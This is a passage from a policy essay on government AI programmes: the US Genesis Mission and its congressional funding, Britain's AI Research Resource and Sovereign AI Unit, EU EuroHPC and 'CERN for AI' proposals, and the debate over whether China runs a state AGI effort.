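The Mission trains models for specific scientific fields. A team at the University of California San Diego is enlarging a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help engineer hardier crops. Another at the University of Washington is building tools to predict and design enzymes. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* describes two projects at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In one, chemical language models will propose molecules that bind rare-earth metals and release them in response to an electric current, and chemists will test the proposals. In the other, the laboratory will train surrogate models, fast approximations of slow physics simulations, so that operators of a fusion device can plan the next pulse from the control room.

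None of these is a frontier model, because a frontier model has to be general-purpose, though they may become the best in the world at one task. The Mission relies on private laboratories for general abilities such as writing code, reading papers and planning experiments. The department promised the July winners access to "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners", along with its own supercomputers.

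One initiative could blur this division. The programme's home page, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025), lists an invitation of 7 August 2026 to apply to a Genesis Open Models Initiative. If the initiative eventually produced a strong general-purpose model that anyone could download, it would be close to the federal model Schneier and Sanders asked for in 2023. But the department's first-year spending on the programme would not have paid for xAI's 2024 training cluster, which cost several billion dollars. A public model near the frontier would need a much larger budget or much larger gifts.

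### Congress and the money

The administration sought a larger budget for 2027, requesting $1.2 billion for the department's new Office of AI and Quantum, using money from Biden's infrastructure law. APS News (2026), the newspaper of the American Physical Society, reported that the money would go to supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. The request included nothing for the American Science Cloud, which the department had called the cornerstone of the Platform's infrastructure. The administration evidently gave supercomputers priority over the service that would share models and data with other researchers.

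Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion the White House requested, according to FedScoop. They do not seem to have objected to the programme's purpose. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported in June that the House committee supported the Mission but wanted more detail on its costs and infrastructure needs. The House bill gives the Office of Science $125 million more than in 2026 and increases support for high-performance computing, quantum computing and AI. In November Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for work related to the Mission across three of the department's offices. That is less than 40 per cent of the White House request, though the two figures do not cover quite the same things.

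Neither plan had become law when Congress returned at the end of November, with less than two weeks to agree on one. The department was funded at 2026 levels under a stopgap that expires at midnight on 11 December. Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican representative from Tennessee, had predicted in October that the bill would pass before then, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

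Gil told FedScoop that the Mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". He described it as a decade-long project and called Congress indispensable. Trump could create the programme by order and companies could lend it models, but a public computer on the scale of the private clusters would need money that only Congress can appropriate.

### Did it take money from other science?

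Physicists worried about this from the start. When the department announced new offices for AI and other priorities in November 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that it would carve them out of the Office of Science. "We can't abandon the rest of science," an anonymous observer told him.

In the spring of 2026 the department began to reorganise its nuclear and particle physics programmes. ScienceInsider, the news service of the journal *Science*, reported that all the physicists it had spoken to expected their programmes to be squeezed to help pay for the Genesis Mission. Almeida (2026) wrote on Granted's company blog that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their 2026 budgets would fall by roughly a third, and that the department was moving the money to the Mission. Congress had rejected the administration's proposal to cut the Office of Science.

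The law for 2026 makes this accusation more serious. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress gave "nuclear research" the largest increase in the science budget, $62 million. If this was the same programme, the department would have been cutting work that Congress had just voted to expand. But the figure of a third comes from a company blog, and the physicists in ScienceInsider were describing what they expected.

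*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported on 20 November that Gil had "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds. His side can point to the totals in Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*, which reports that funding for the Office of Science reached $8.4 billion under Gil and that its ten laboratories had a record operating budget of $9.8 billion. Some of the Mission's first awards also drew on the tax law, so not all of its money came from the physics programmes.

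The Office of Science's total budget did not shrink, but some money seems likely to have moved between its programmes. Outsiders cannot tell how much without a breakdown of spending by programme. The department's $434 million of first-year spending on the Mission equals about 5 per cent of the Office's $8.4 billion budget. Taking that amount evenly from every programme would be a nuisance, but a small programme that had to supply much of it would suffer badly.

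Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, told Riddle that officials informed him abruptly in January that he could not renew a federal grant because the programme was ending. He then won funding from the Genesis Mission because his laboratory was already developing AI to design synthetic genomes, an option that a biologist with no use for AI would not have had.

Scientists have not opposed the Mission itself. In September 2026 the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories, asked the administration for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in 2028. Its top recommendation was more money for core research in the physical sciences. It also proposed increases of $400 million for foundational research and $600 million for national missions, including the Genesis Mission. So even defenders of basic science expect more from Congress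 if they also ask for AI funding.

The apparent losers were nuclear and particle physicists, and the winners were mostly civilian scientists who use AI, so this is not quite the crowding out that would threaten public AI. A closer threat came from the President's budget for 2027, which would cut the National Science Foundation, the NAIRR's parent, from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. Writing in Tech Policy Press, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator welcomed the Genesis competition but worried that it came alongside this cut. But the Mission may not have caused the cut, since an administration that wanted a smaller foundation could have proposed it anyway.

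### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

In the July announcement, Gil looked forward to what is possible "when AI and science advance together". On 8 October, nine days after Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", Gil praised teams that had shown what is possible "when SI is integrated with scientific expertise, data, and computing". The October release, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses both terms. For example, the RNA team in San Diego will train "SI models" in a project whose title includes "AI Advantage".

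Writers soon applied the new term to earlier events as well. Black Engineer's report on the first anniversary describes the 2025 order as a national effort to harness "superintelligence", a word that does not appear in the order.

On the White House website si.gov, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* states, "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The page, which again uses the term simply to mean AI, presents the Genesis Mission as the flagship initiative in "SI-for-Science", alongside a programme to teach "SI literacy" in schools and a competition for pupils.

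The race was not new either, since Trump had described a race for dominance in AI in the opening lines of the order a year earlier. The site's claim that whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security rewards also closely follows a sentence in his AI Action Plan of July 2025, which referred to AI rather than SI and to military benefits rather than security rewards.

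The department does not appear to have changed anything of substance when it changed its vocabulary. The October projects are larger versions of the kind it chose in July. The biggest change that autumn was the growth in industry's pledges, which had begun under the old vocabulary. For the coming year, Gil promised more funding rounds, fellowships and work on the Platform. The fellowships would place about 100 doctoral students at both a national laboratory and a company, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026).

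The wording could still matter abroad. Garrison Lovely warned in 2024 that a declared American race to AGI might provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. An analyst in Beijing who reads si.gov can't easily tell that the race for Super Intelligence includes a school competition and a better way to extract rare earths, and a cautious analyst might take the phrase literally.

### Both kinds of project?

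The Genesis Mission is a science programme with a security branch. As far as is publicly known, the government is not using it to build a frontier model or direct the building of one, so it is not a state frontier project. Most of its known projects belong to universities, and its general-purpose models come from companies the government does not own. Its mission has not drifted towards security either, because Trump named security as an aim in the founding order.

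The Mission is less clearly public AI. It fits the broad definition because it provides computers, data and models for public purposes. But it does not give everyone access, as the Public AI Network requires, and its annual report goes to the President. It is closer to the public capacity that Sitaraman and Pascal wanted, except in how much of it companies supply.

Classified work could change this assessment. The Platform's rules allow it, the Pentagon has promised a large contribution, and the department does not say what the weapons laboratories do. If a classified part of the Mission were training a frontier model, the Mission would also be a state frontier project, and the published awards would look the same. Nothing public suggests that this is happening, and the failure of the $1.2 billion request makes it less likely, because the computers needed to train such a model are hard to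 pay for without Congress noticing.

The Mission would still be easier to turn into a state frontier project than the NAIRR, because it already has much of what a security programme needs, including vetted users, classification rules and a security mission. Under the order, the Energy Secretary reviews the list of national challenges every year with the science adviser and other agencies, and updates it to match "emerging national needs" and the administration's priorities. A future Secretary could add AGI to the list without a new law. The university projects could continue alongside it, which would be layering. However, the order makes the whole Mission dependent on funding from Congress.

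## Public computing in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Unlike the NAIRR, Britain and the European Union have bought AI supercomputers, and they have opened them to outside users. If public computing drifts from its mission once it has hardware that others would want to take over, the drift should be visible in their records.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government announced the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in 2023 as part of a £900 million investment in computing. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *One of Europe's fastest supercomputers to be built in Bristol*, many kinds of organisation would use AIRR's main computer, Isambard-AI, for work such as drug discovery and climate research. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who led the project at the University of Bristol, called it one of the first large "open" AI supercomputers.

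Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips. It went into full service in summer 2025 and ranked 11th in the world that November, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. The AIRR's other machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Together the two machines have about a fifteenth as many processors as xAI's first cluster.

The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes AIRR's purpose as fixing an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI researchers. The intended users are public researchers, academics and small and medium-sized companies. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU hours to test their code, and small companies can get up to 20,000 to develop a product before launch. Every project must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

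The UK government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI to universities, companies, public bodies and other organisations. It listed six priority fields: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. None of them is military, although some have military uses. Applicants score one another's proposals, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, chooses among the strong ones partly by lottery. This process would make it awkward for a minister to steer time to a weapons project.

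Officials make the final allocation and may pause any user's work to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements", which could mean a pandemic as easily as a war. The largest award available, 1.4 million hours, equals about 160 chips running for a year. That is enough to train a useful scientific model, but not a frontier model.

### Reserved time

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 soon shelved £500 million that the Conservatives had promised the AI Research Resource (AIRR). A year later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology committed over £1 billion in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. The argument for the money had widened by then. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that computing was critical to "sovereign capability" as well as to science and industry.

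DSIT also set new principles for allocating time on the AIRR. Under one, "Inclusivity, but not equality", anyone may apply, but officials will concentrate capacity on the most credible projects. Another lets the government use the AIRR quickly in crises such as public health threats and "security scenarios".

Two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, have their own tracks and decide who uses them. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and ministers had already promised it priority access to the AIRR when they set it up in November 2023. The Sovereign AI Unit backs British AI companies and was created after the AIRR began.

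The Unit first offered computing power to researchers. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, which closed on 7 July 2025, asked applicants to show that they had done frontier AI research and that they lacked computing power rather than expertise. By the following spring, the Unit was offering start-ups up to 1 million fully funded GPU hours each, according to DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*.

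Demand soon exceeded what the machines could supply. In three months the Unit received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could provide only about 48 million in a year, even if every chip ran continuously. The Unit responded in June 2026 by doubling the time set aside for its start-ups.

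It did not say where the extra hours would come from. The government's guidance that month still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn, so the hours probably came out of a fixed total, leaving fewer for other users. The summer's open competition is evidence against this, because it let one project request up to 1.4 million hours, while an earlier route, Innovator, had capped requests at 150,000. A breakdown of hours by track would show whether academics had lost out.

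This is layering, because Sovereign AI adds an industrial purpose while the civic routes remain open. It offers AIRR time to a small number of "strategically significant" companies, under a much narrower test than academics face.

The AIRR also seems likely to fall further behind the frontier. DSIT expected demand for computing at the frontier of AI to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, but it planned to expand the AIRR only 20-fold. It accepted that public machines would make up only a small share of national capacity.

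In the roadmap's annex, DSIT's map of the public research and innovation computing ecosystem includes the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. This is probably not evidence of military drift, because the map covers all public computing, including the Met Office's weather-forecasting computer, and the entry does not show that weapons scientists use the AIRR.

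### From AI safety to AI security

Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

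The Institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The Institute would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping two subjects and adding a team. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Both men had reason to play down the change, but Hogarth was largely right about the main risks, because the Institute had studied how models might help with weapons and hacking since 2023. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, that the new name better reflected this focus.

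The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, took the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security (*AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*). The government had announced only that the partners would assess risks, but the same tests could help an army choose a model, and the announcement contains no rule against using them that way.

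The change fits layering better than conversion, because security was already part of the remit and the crime work was added alongside it. The loss of work on bias may matter more to advocates of public AI than the new name. Public accountability is supposed to catch harms such as a biased model in a benefits office, and responsibility for catching them now falls to others.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, where a new AI Taskforce was to run the government's AI strategy, with the aims of growth and better public services. The Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests companies' frontier models and does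 not train its own.

The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The Sovereign AI Unit

The British government first proposed the Unit in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and launched its £500 million investment fund in April 2026. Like a venture capital firm, the Unit buys shares in young companies, typically for £1 million to £10 million. It also offers benefits that a private investor could not, such as supercomputer time and visa decisions within one working day.

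At the launch of Sovereign AI, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called AI "non-negotiable for our national security" and said that Britain had to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). She promised that an independent committee would choose the investments without political interference. An earlier ministerial answer to Parliament, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, says that the Unit will help businesses become "national champions in critical domains" and names defence, healthcare and computing as high-impact sectors.

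So the Unit has not drifted into defence, which was among its priorities before it made an investment. Its defence work did become much more visible in late 2026:

- On 23 November the fund announced a stake in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training and testing autonomous weapons and other defence systems. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* describes this as the fund's first investment directly alongside the government's national security fund.
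- On 2 December the first two contracts in a £180 million procurement scheme went to Arondite and Doubleword. Arondite will receive £3.1 million to help the Ministry of Defence swap AI models from different suppliers in and out of its systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

Doubleword's £2 million contract is closer to public AI. Over 18 months, the company will give the government access to leading open-weight models on computers in Britain, and it aims to halve the cost of running them. The arrangement partly resembles the federal models that Schneier and Sanders proposed, but its users will be officials, not the public.

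Most of the fund's other known investments are civilian. Its first was in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. In November it joined a funding round of over £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* lists reducing reliance on overseas technology as one reason for the investment. At the last Budget the Chancellor added £140 million to the fund and extended its remit to robotics and other physical and industrial AI, which could be used in factories or by armies.

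Defence companies may already be using the AIRR. Kendall said in April that the Unit had signed five agreements giving it first refusal on a company's next funding round, some with defence and security companies. According to Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company*, six companies were receiving AIRR time, and the Unit had first-refusal agreements with some of them. The recipients probably include some of the defence and security companies, though neither account names a defence company with time on Isambard-AI. If one does have time there, the Unit has brought military work onto a computer the government built for researchers, without changing the rules that academics apply under.

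The same article reports that the Unit and the state-owned British Business Bank have both bought shares in Ineffable Intelligence, the investment that comes nearest to the frontier. The company, led by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, aims to build algorithms that learn from experience. The size of the stakes is secret. Nothing suggests that ministers direct the company's research, so it is not a state frontier project, but Britain might get one through a company of this kind.

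The Unit is less open than the AIRR on all four questions. It chooses its beneficiaries, treats the amounts it invests as commercially sensitive, and relies on a committee designed to be independent of ministers. Since July 2026 it has also been less clear whom the Unit answers to. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office and the new business department now share its governance.

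### EuroHPC and its access rules

The European Union buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, industry associations and more than 30 countries that began in 2018. Its machines include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. The EU pays part of the cost of each and gets a matching share of the computing time. Britain belongs to EuroHPC too, and DSIT wants British researchers to make more use of the membership.

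Council Regulation 2021/1173, which replaced the original regulation of 2018, opens the EU's share of computing time to public and private users in the EU and in countries associated with its research and digital programmes. They are to use the machines mainly for research and innovation, with a focus on civilian applications, and commercial use is limited to a fifth of the EU's time. The civilian requirement is looser than that of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, whose regulation requires an exclusive focus on civil applications. The rules for the machines therefore discouraged military projects from the start but did not ban them.

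Sovereignty was also a concern from the start. EuroHPC's mission under the 2021 regulation includes building a supercomputer supply chain that is less exposed to disruption.

In June 2024 the EU amended the regulation to create AI factories, which are centres that combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and technical support. Start-ups and small companies get special access, and one of the main uses is training large general-purpose models. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories. The amendment moved the supercomputers from pure research towards business, much as the Sovereign AI Unit did with the AIRR, but did not make defence a purpose.

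In April 2025, as part of its plan to rearm Europe, the European Commission proposed letting several civilian funds support more defence-related investment, including the Digital Europe Programme, which provides much of the EU's money for EuroHPC. The European Parliament and member states agreed on the package late that year. In October 2025 the Commission also included defence among the target sectors of its Apply AI strategy for getting European industry to use AI.

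These decisions make military and dual-use work easier to justify on European machines than it was in 2021. They are weaker evidence of mission drift than giving computing time to a defence ministry would be, because a fund can pay for several things at once and EuroHPC still decides who uses each computer. The European case therefore looks like early layering, with the new purpose clearer in the funding rules than in the access rules.

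EuroHPC is also more open than the Sovereign AI Unit about its users. It names the projects that are awarded computing time, and the European Parliament examines its accounts each year. It does not train frontier models, but it has helped companies that want to. When the French company Mistral AI released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of EuroHPC's Leonardo supercomputer.

### A CERN for AI

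The 19 AI factories are too small to train a leading frontier model, and for years some Europeans have wanted something bigger. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva where many countries share one set of machines and publish their findings. The proposals that use this name differ widely.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one of the first proposals for an international AI project, in the *New York Times* in 2017. He thought that university laboratories were too small to solve the hard problems in AI and that companies had too little reason to share their answers. He suggested that an international project could work on problems such as building machines that truly understand medical papers, and that the result would be a public good. His article was about science and medicine, and he did not argue for military work in it.

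LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for training AI, was more specific about hardware. In a March 2023 petition, it asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to fund a facility with at least 100,000 AI chips to train open-source models at the scale of the best private ones. It also asked for safety laboratories with security levels like those in biological research. LAION's main complaint was that a few large companies controlled the technology, and it wanted small firms and academics to be able to build on the models. Its proposal was for a state frontier project with a civic purpose, in nearly the same form that Schneier and Sanders proposed a few months later.

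The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the most detailed plan in January 2025. It proposed an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. Countries would join at different levels, with fewer taking part in the most sensitive work. The think tank justified the plan partly on grounds of European competitiveness and resilience. Such a laboratory could do excellent safety research, but its inner tier would be open to far fewer people than LAION's facility, and access restrictions would already be in place if a government wanted to put classified work there.

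Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, adopted the comparison with CERN in July 2024, when she proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources in the same way. The Commission then used the comparison for two quite different purposes.

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for several AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Private investors would provide most of the money, and the Commission described the partnership with industry as "akin to a CERN for AI". By June it had received 76 proposals from 16 countries, and in January 2026 the EU amended the EuroHPC regulation again to give the gigafactories a legal basis. They would be large enough to train a frontier model, but they would be very different from a shared laboratory, because companies would own much of the hardware and sell time on it, and no public body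 would have the job of building a model there.

The second is the Resource for AI Science in Europe, or RAISE, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It links researchers, data and computing for AI in science. Horizon Europe's rule about civil applications covers RAISE, which is therefore closer to the civic version of the idea than the gigafactories are. Its funding is well under one per cent of what the Centre for Future Generations estimated its own plan would cost.

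### What sovereignty is for

Britain and the EU both cite "sovereignty" to justify their spending, and its defenders present it as a civic aim. DSIT defines it as being able to direct computing to national priorities, protect sensitive data and support public services "on our own terms", using machines physically in Britain, and says it does not mean isolation or self-sufficiency. By this definition, a hospital that runs its own model is sovereign in the same way as a town that owns its waterworks.

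The American restrictions on Anthropic's newest models in 2026 strengthened this case. In the University of Oxford's *Parliament UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre there, said that the question for Parliament was whether Britain had "reliable, sovereign access to the frontier". A British hospital or bank could reasonably want a supplier whose service the US government cannot cut off.

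DSIT also uses the language of a race in its roadmap, which has sections headed "A global race" and "Ensuring the UK is a leader, not a laggard". When the government invested in Agon, the company's chief executive, Tristam Constant, said that Europe was "in an AI arms race". Ministers published his remark in their press release, though they did not use the phrase themselves.

Sovereignty can also benefit a small number of companies. City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs 'British winners'* reports a warning from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, that AI might concentrate power in a few technology firms. The institute wanted ministers to share out the returns on public investment. A British champion would reduce dependence on American companies, but its customers would have no more say over it than they have over OpenAI.

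These programmes offer only partial independence, because Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips and the Sovereign AI Unit's early projects included partnerships with the American company Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. How much more a country needs depends on the kind of sovereignty it wants. To avoid being cut off from foreign AI, it needs a good model that it can run on its own computers, and Doubleword's £2 million contract is a cheap start. Leading the world would take clusters like the gigafactories and a developer able to use their full capacity, and a government that pays for both will want some say in what the developer builds.

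## Whether China is running a state AGI programme

The case for an American state project depends on the existence, or at least the threat, of a Chinese one. In 2024 the US-China Commission recommended a race to AGI without showing that Beijing was in it, as Garrison Lovely complained. Specialists have since studied Chinese policy documents, laboratory websites and funding plans, and they still disagree, partly because people confuse three claims: that China wants to lead in AI, that its leaders are committed to AGI, and that they have one secret or centralised effort to build it. Each of the first two claims could be true without the one after it.

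### What the Chinese state does

The Chinese state is active at every layer of the AI stack. At the bottom, it supports chip makers with subsidies, competitions and public investment funds, because the United States has barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful chips to China. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) gives the example of Huawei's Ascend chips, which the state-owned manufacturer SMIC helps to produce, but judges them far from competitive. SMIC cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits, and Huawei has no credible substitute for the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips.

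Governments also provide computing power. Several national agencies are building a network to pool it for researchers and companies. A related scheme puts data centres in the west, where land is cheap, to process data from the more crowded east. In Beijing, a city-owned energy company opened a computing platform for researchers and start-ups. As described, the platform is similar to what California plans for CalCompute.

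The National Data Administration, created in 2023, organises government data, including surveillance data, for training AI. Sitaraman and Parek cite early evidence that companies that had access to surveillance data to build tools for the government went on to develop commercial products faster.

Local budgets tightened after about 2021, and according to RAND's *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, the party-state now acts more as an investor and coordinator, through guidance funds, targeted credit, tax incentives and rules on what public bodies must buy. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that Beijing has launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, but also that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years, which suggests that the effort is not concentrated on one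 goal.

State support has probably helped China's AI industry, but it has not been the main driver. *Full Stack*, a RAND study (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation at private companies. It also reports waste, including inefficient allocation of AI chips, which are scarce in China.

"AI Plus", China's policy of putting AI to use across the whole economy, first appeared in the government's 2024 work report. The Communist Party's recommendations for the five-year plan that began in 2026 confirmed it, according to the East Asian Institute (2026) in Singapore. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidance covering science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation. Its main numerical targets are for take-up of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by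 2030. The results may be less impressive than the targets, since MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* describes cash-strapped local governments following the trend.

### State-corporate fusion

Sitaraman and Parek sort public AI programmes into four approaches. A government can buy or borrow services from companies, as the NAIRR does. It can fund a network of universities, like Empire AI, or run a service itself, like Japan's public AI cloud. The fourth approach, state-corporate fusion, occurs where the government already has a large presence in the private sector through investment funds and state-owned enterprises. Companies work partly as extensions of the state. They can recruit abroad and deal with foreign firms in ways a ministry cannot, and the state gives them finance and favourable rules in return.

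China is their main example. National and local governments own stakes in young AI companies and have become key providers of venture capital. Officials and founders also know each other socially, often from university, and many founders studied or taught at Tsinghua, which has close ties to the leadership. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the ruling families similarly invest royal fortunes in AI projects while running government agencies. The drawback in both countries is that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a decision serves the public or the people who made it.

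China's programmes count as public AI here because Sitaraman and Parek use the term for any government effort to build AI infrastructure. They leave out regulation of private companies, which Sitaraman and Pascal included a year earlier. China's programmes would fail the Public AI Network's test, which requires that the public have ultimate control.

Fusion makes a state frontier project harder to recognise. A minority stake and a shared university give officials influence over a laboratory, but they do not show that officials choose which models it trains. A government with that much influence could also direct a private laboratory without founding a new one, so the absence of a dedicated state laboratory like Los Alamos is less reassuring in China than it would be elsewhere. The United States has moved slightly in the same direction, with its stake in Intel and Trump's talk of stakes in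 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The wish to lead

China clearly wants to lead in AI. In its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI was a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged it to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

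The armed forces have similar ambitions. Xi has made "intelligentization", the integration of AI into military operations, a top priority. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes the army's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding American military capabilities by mid-century.

None of this requires AGI. The 2017 plan measured success partly by the size of the core AI industry, which was to pass 1 trillion yuan by 2030. An industry that large would not need to have replaced most human thinking. The ambition to lead is not unique to China either, as British ministers also write about wanting to be a leader and not a laggard.

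### Are its leaders committed to AGI?

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, makes the fullest case that China is running a state AGI programme in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He starts from the 2017 plan, in which the State Council listed the theory of "data-driven general artificial intelligence" among its research aims. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. The city published measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI", Anhui province adopted a three-year plan, and Shanghai divided AGI into subfields in April 2025. Johnson thinks the AI Plus guidance then made AGI a national goal. He argues that Chinese leaders treat frontier research and wide adoption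 as two halves of one strategy, so Westerners are wrong to call the policy merely practical.

Johnson shows that the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* has spread through Chinese government. He translates it as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, the kind that already runs in chatbots. The more than 120 companies that entered a competition in Inner Mongolia to find applications for it were presumably working with general-purpose AI. Johnson also treats a remark by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that AGI is a certainty as evidence of what the party-state believes, but Wu runs a company that sells AI.

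Johnson's reading of the AI Plus guidance is the weakest step in his argument. Gong Ke, a Chinese engineer and former university president, told a Davos panel that the guidance does not mention AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Gong added that the government understands the importance of AGI but puts more emphasis on adoption. Johnson gets round the omission by treating AI agents and large models as "AGI-adjacent".

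Johnson omits better evidence, the Politburo's own discussion of the subject in April 2023. According to the official account of the meeting, officials were to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, encourage innovation and guard against risks. Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) mentions the discussion, but also notes that China has not officially made AGI a national goal. The meeting took place five months after ChatGPT was released, so Politburo members may well have meant systems like it.

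Several specialists think China's real aim is the adoption of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, the lead author of the RAND study, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (Chan, 2026). The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and AEI's *China’s AI Strategy* (2025) finds Chinese policymakers far more concerned with spreading AI in the near term. Chinese companies mostly talk less about AGI than American ones do, though Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions.

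The sceptics have the stronger case. A leadership committed to AGI would probably give it a budget or a deadline, but the State Council has set numerical targets for adoption and none for AGI. Johnson could reply that adoption and frontier research support each other, so a separate target is unnecessary. Some officials may think this way, but the argument makes his thesis very hard to test, because almost any spending on AI would confirm it.

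Policy could also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how leaders have moved between controlling AI and promoting growth since 2017, depending on how strong they thought China's technology and economy were. Most of the evidence on both sides dates from 2025, and the leaders' view of AGI may have changed since.

### Is there one central effort?

William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET have found a good deal of AGI work below the level of the Politburo. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects in one of the city's development zones. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's administration announced a general AI platform to serve local industry. In 2022 Peking University set up an institute in the zone under Song-Chun Zhu, who also directs BIGAI.

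Zhu's group is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that draws on data about individuals, groups and public services. Zhu says it will help to manage very large cities, for example by monitoring population flows. His researchers also hope that an AI acting in a realistic environment, guided by values they give it in advance, will become general in a way that a model trained on text cannot. China's main science funder included such simulations in its guide to AGI research.

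The Chinese state does fund programmes to build AGI. Judged only by their stated purpose, BIGAI and the Wuhan institutes come close to being state frontier projects.

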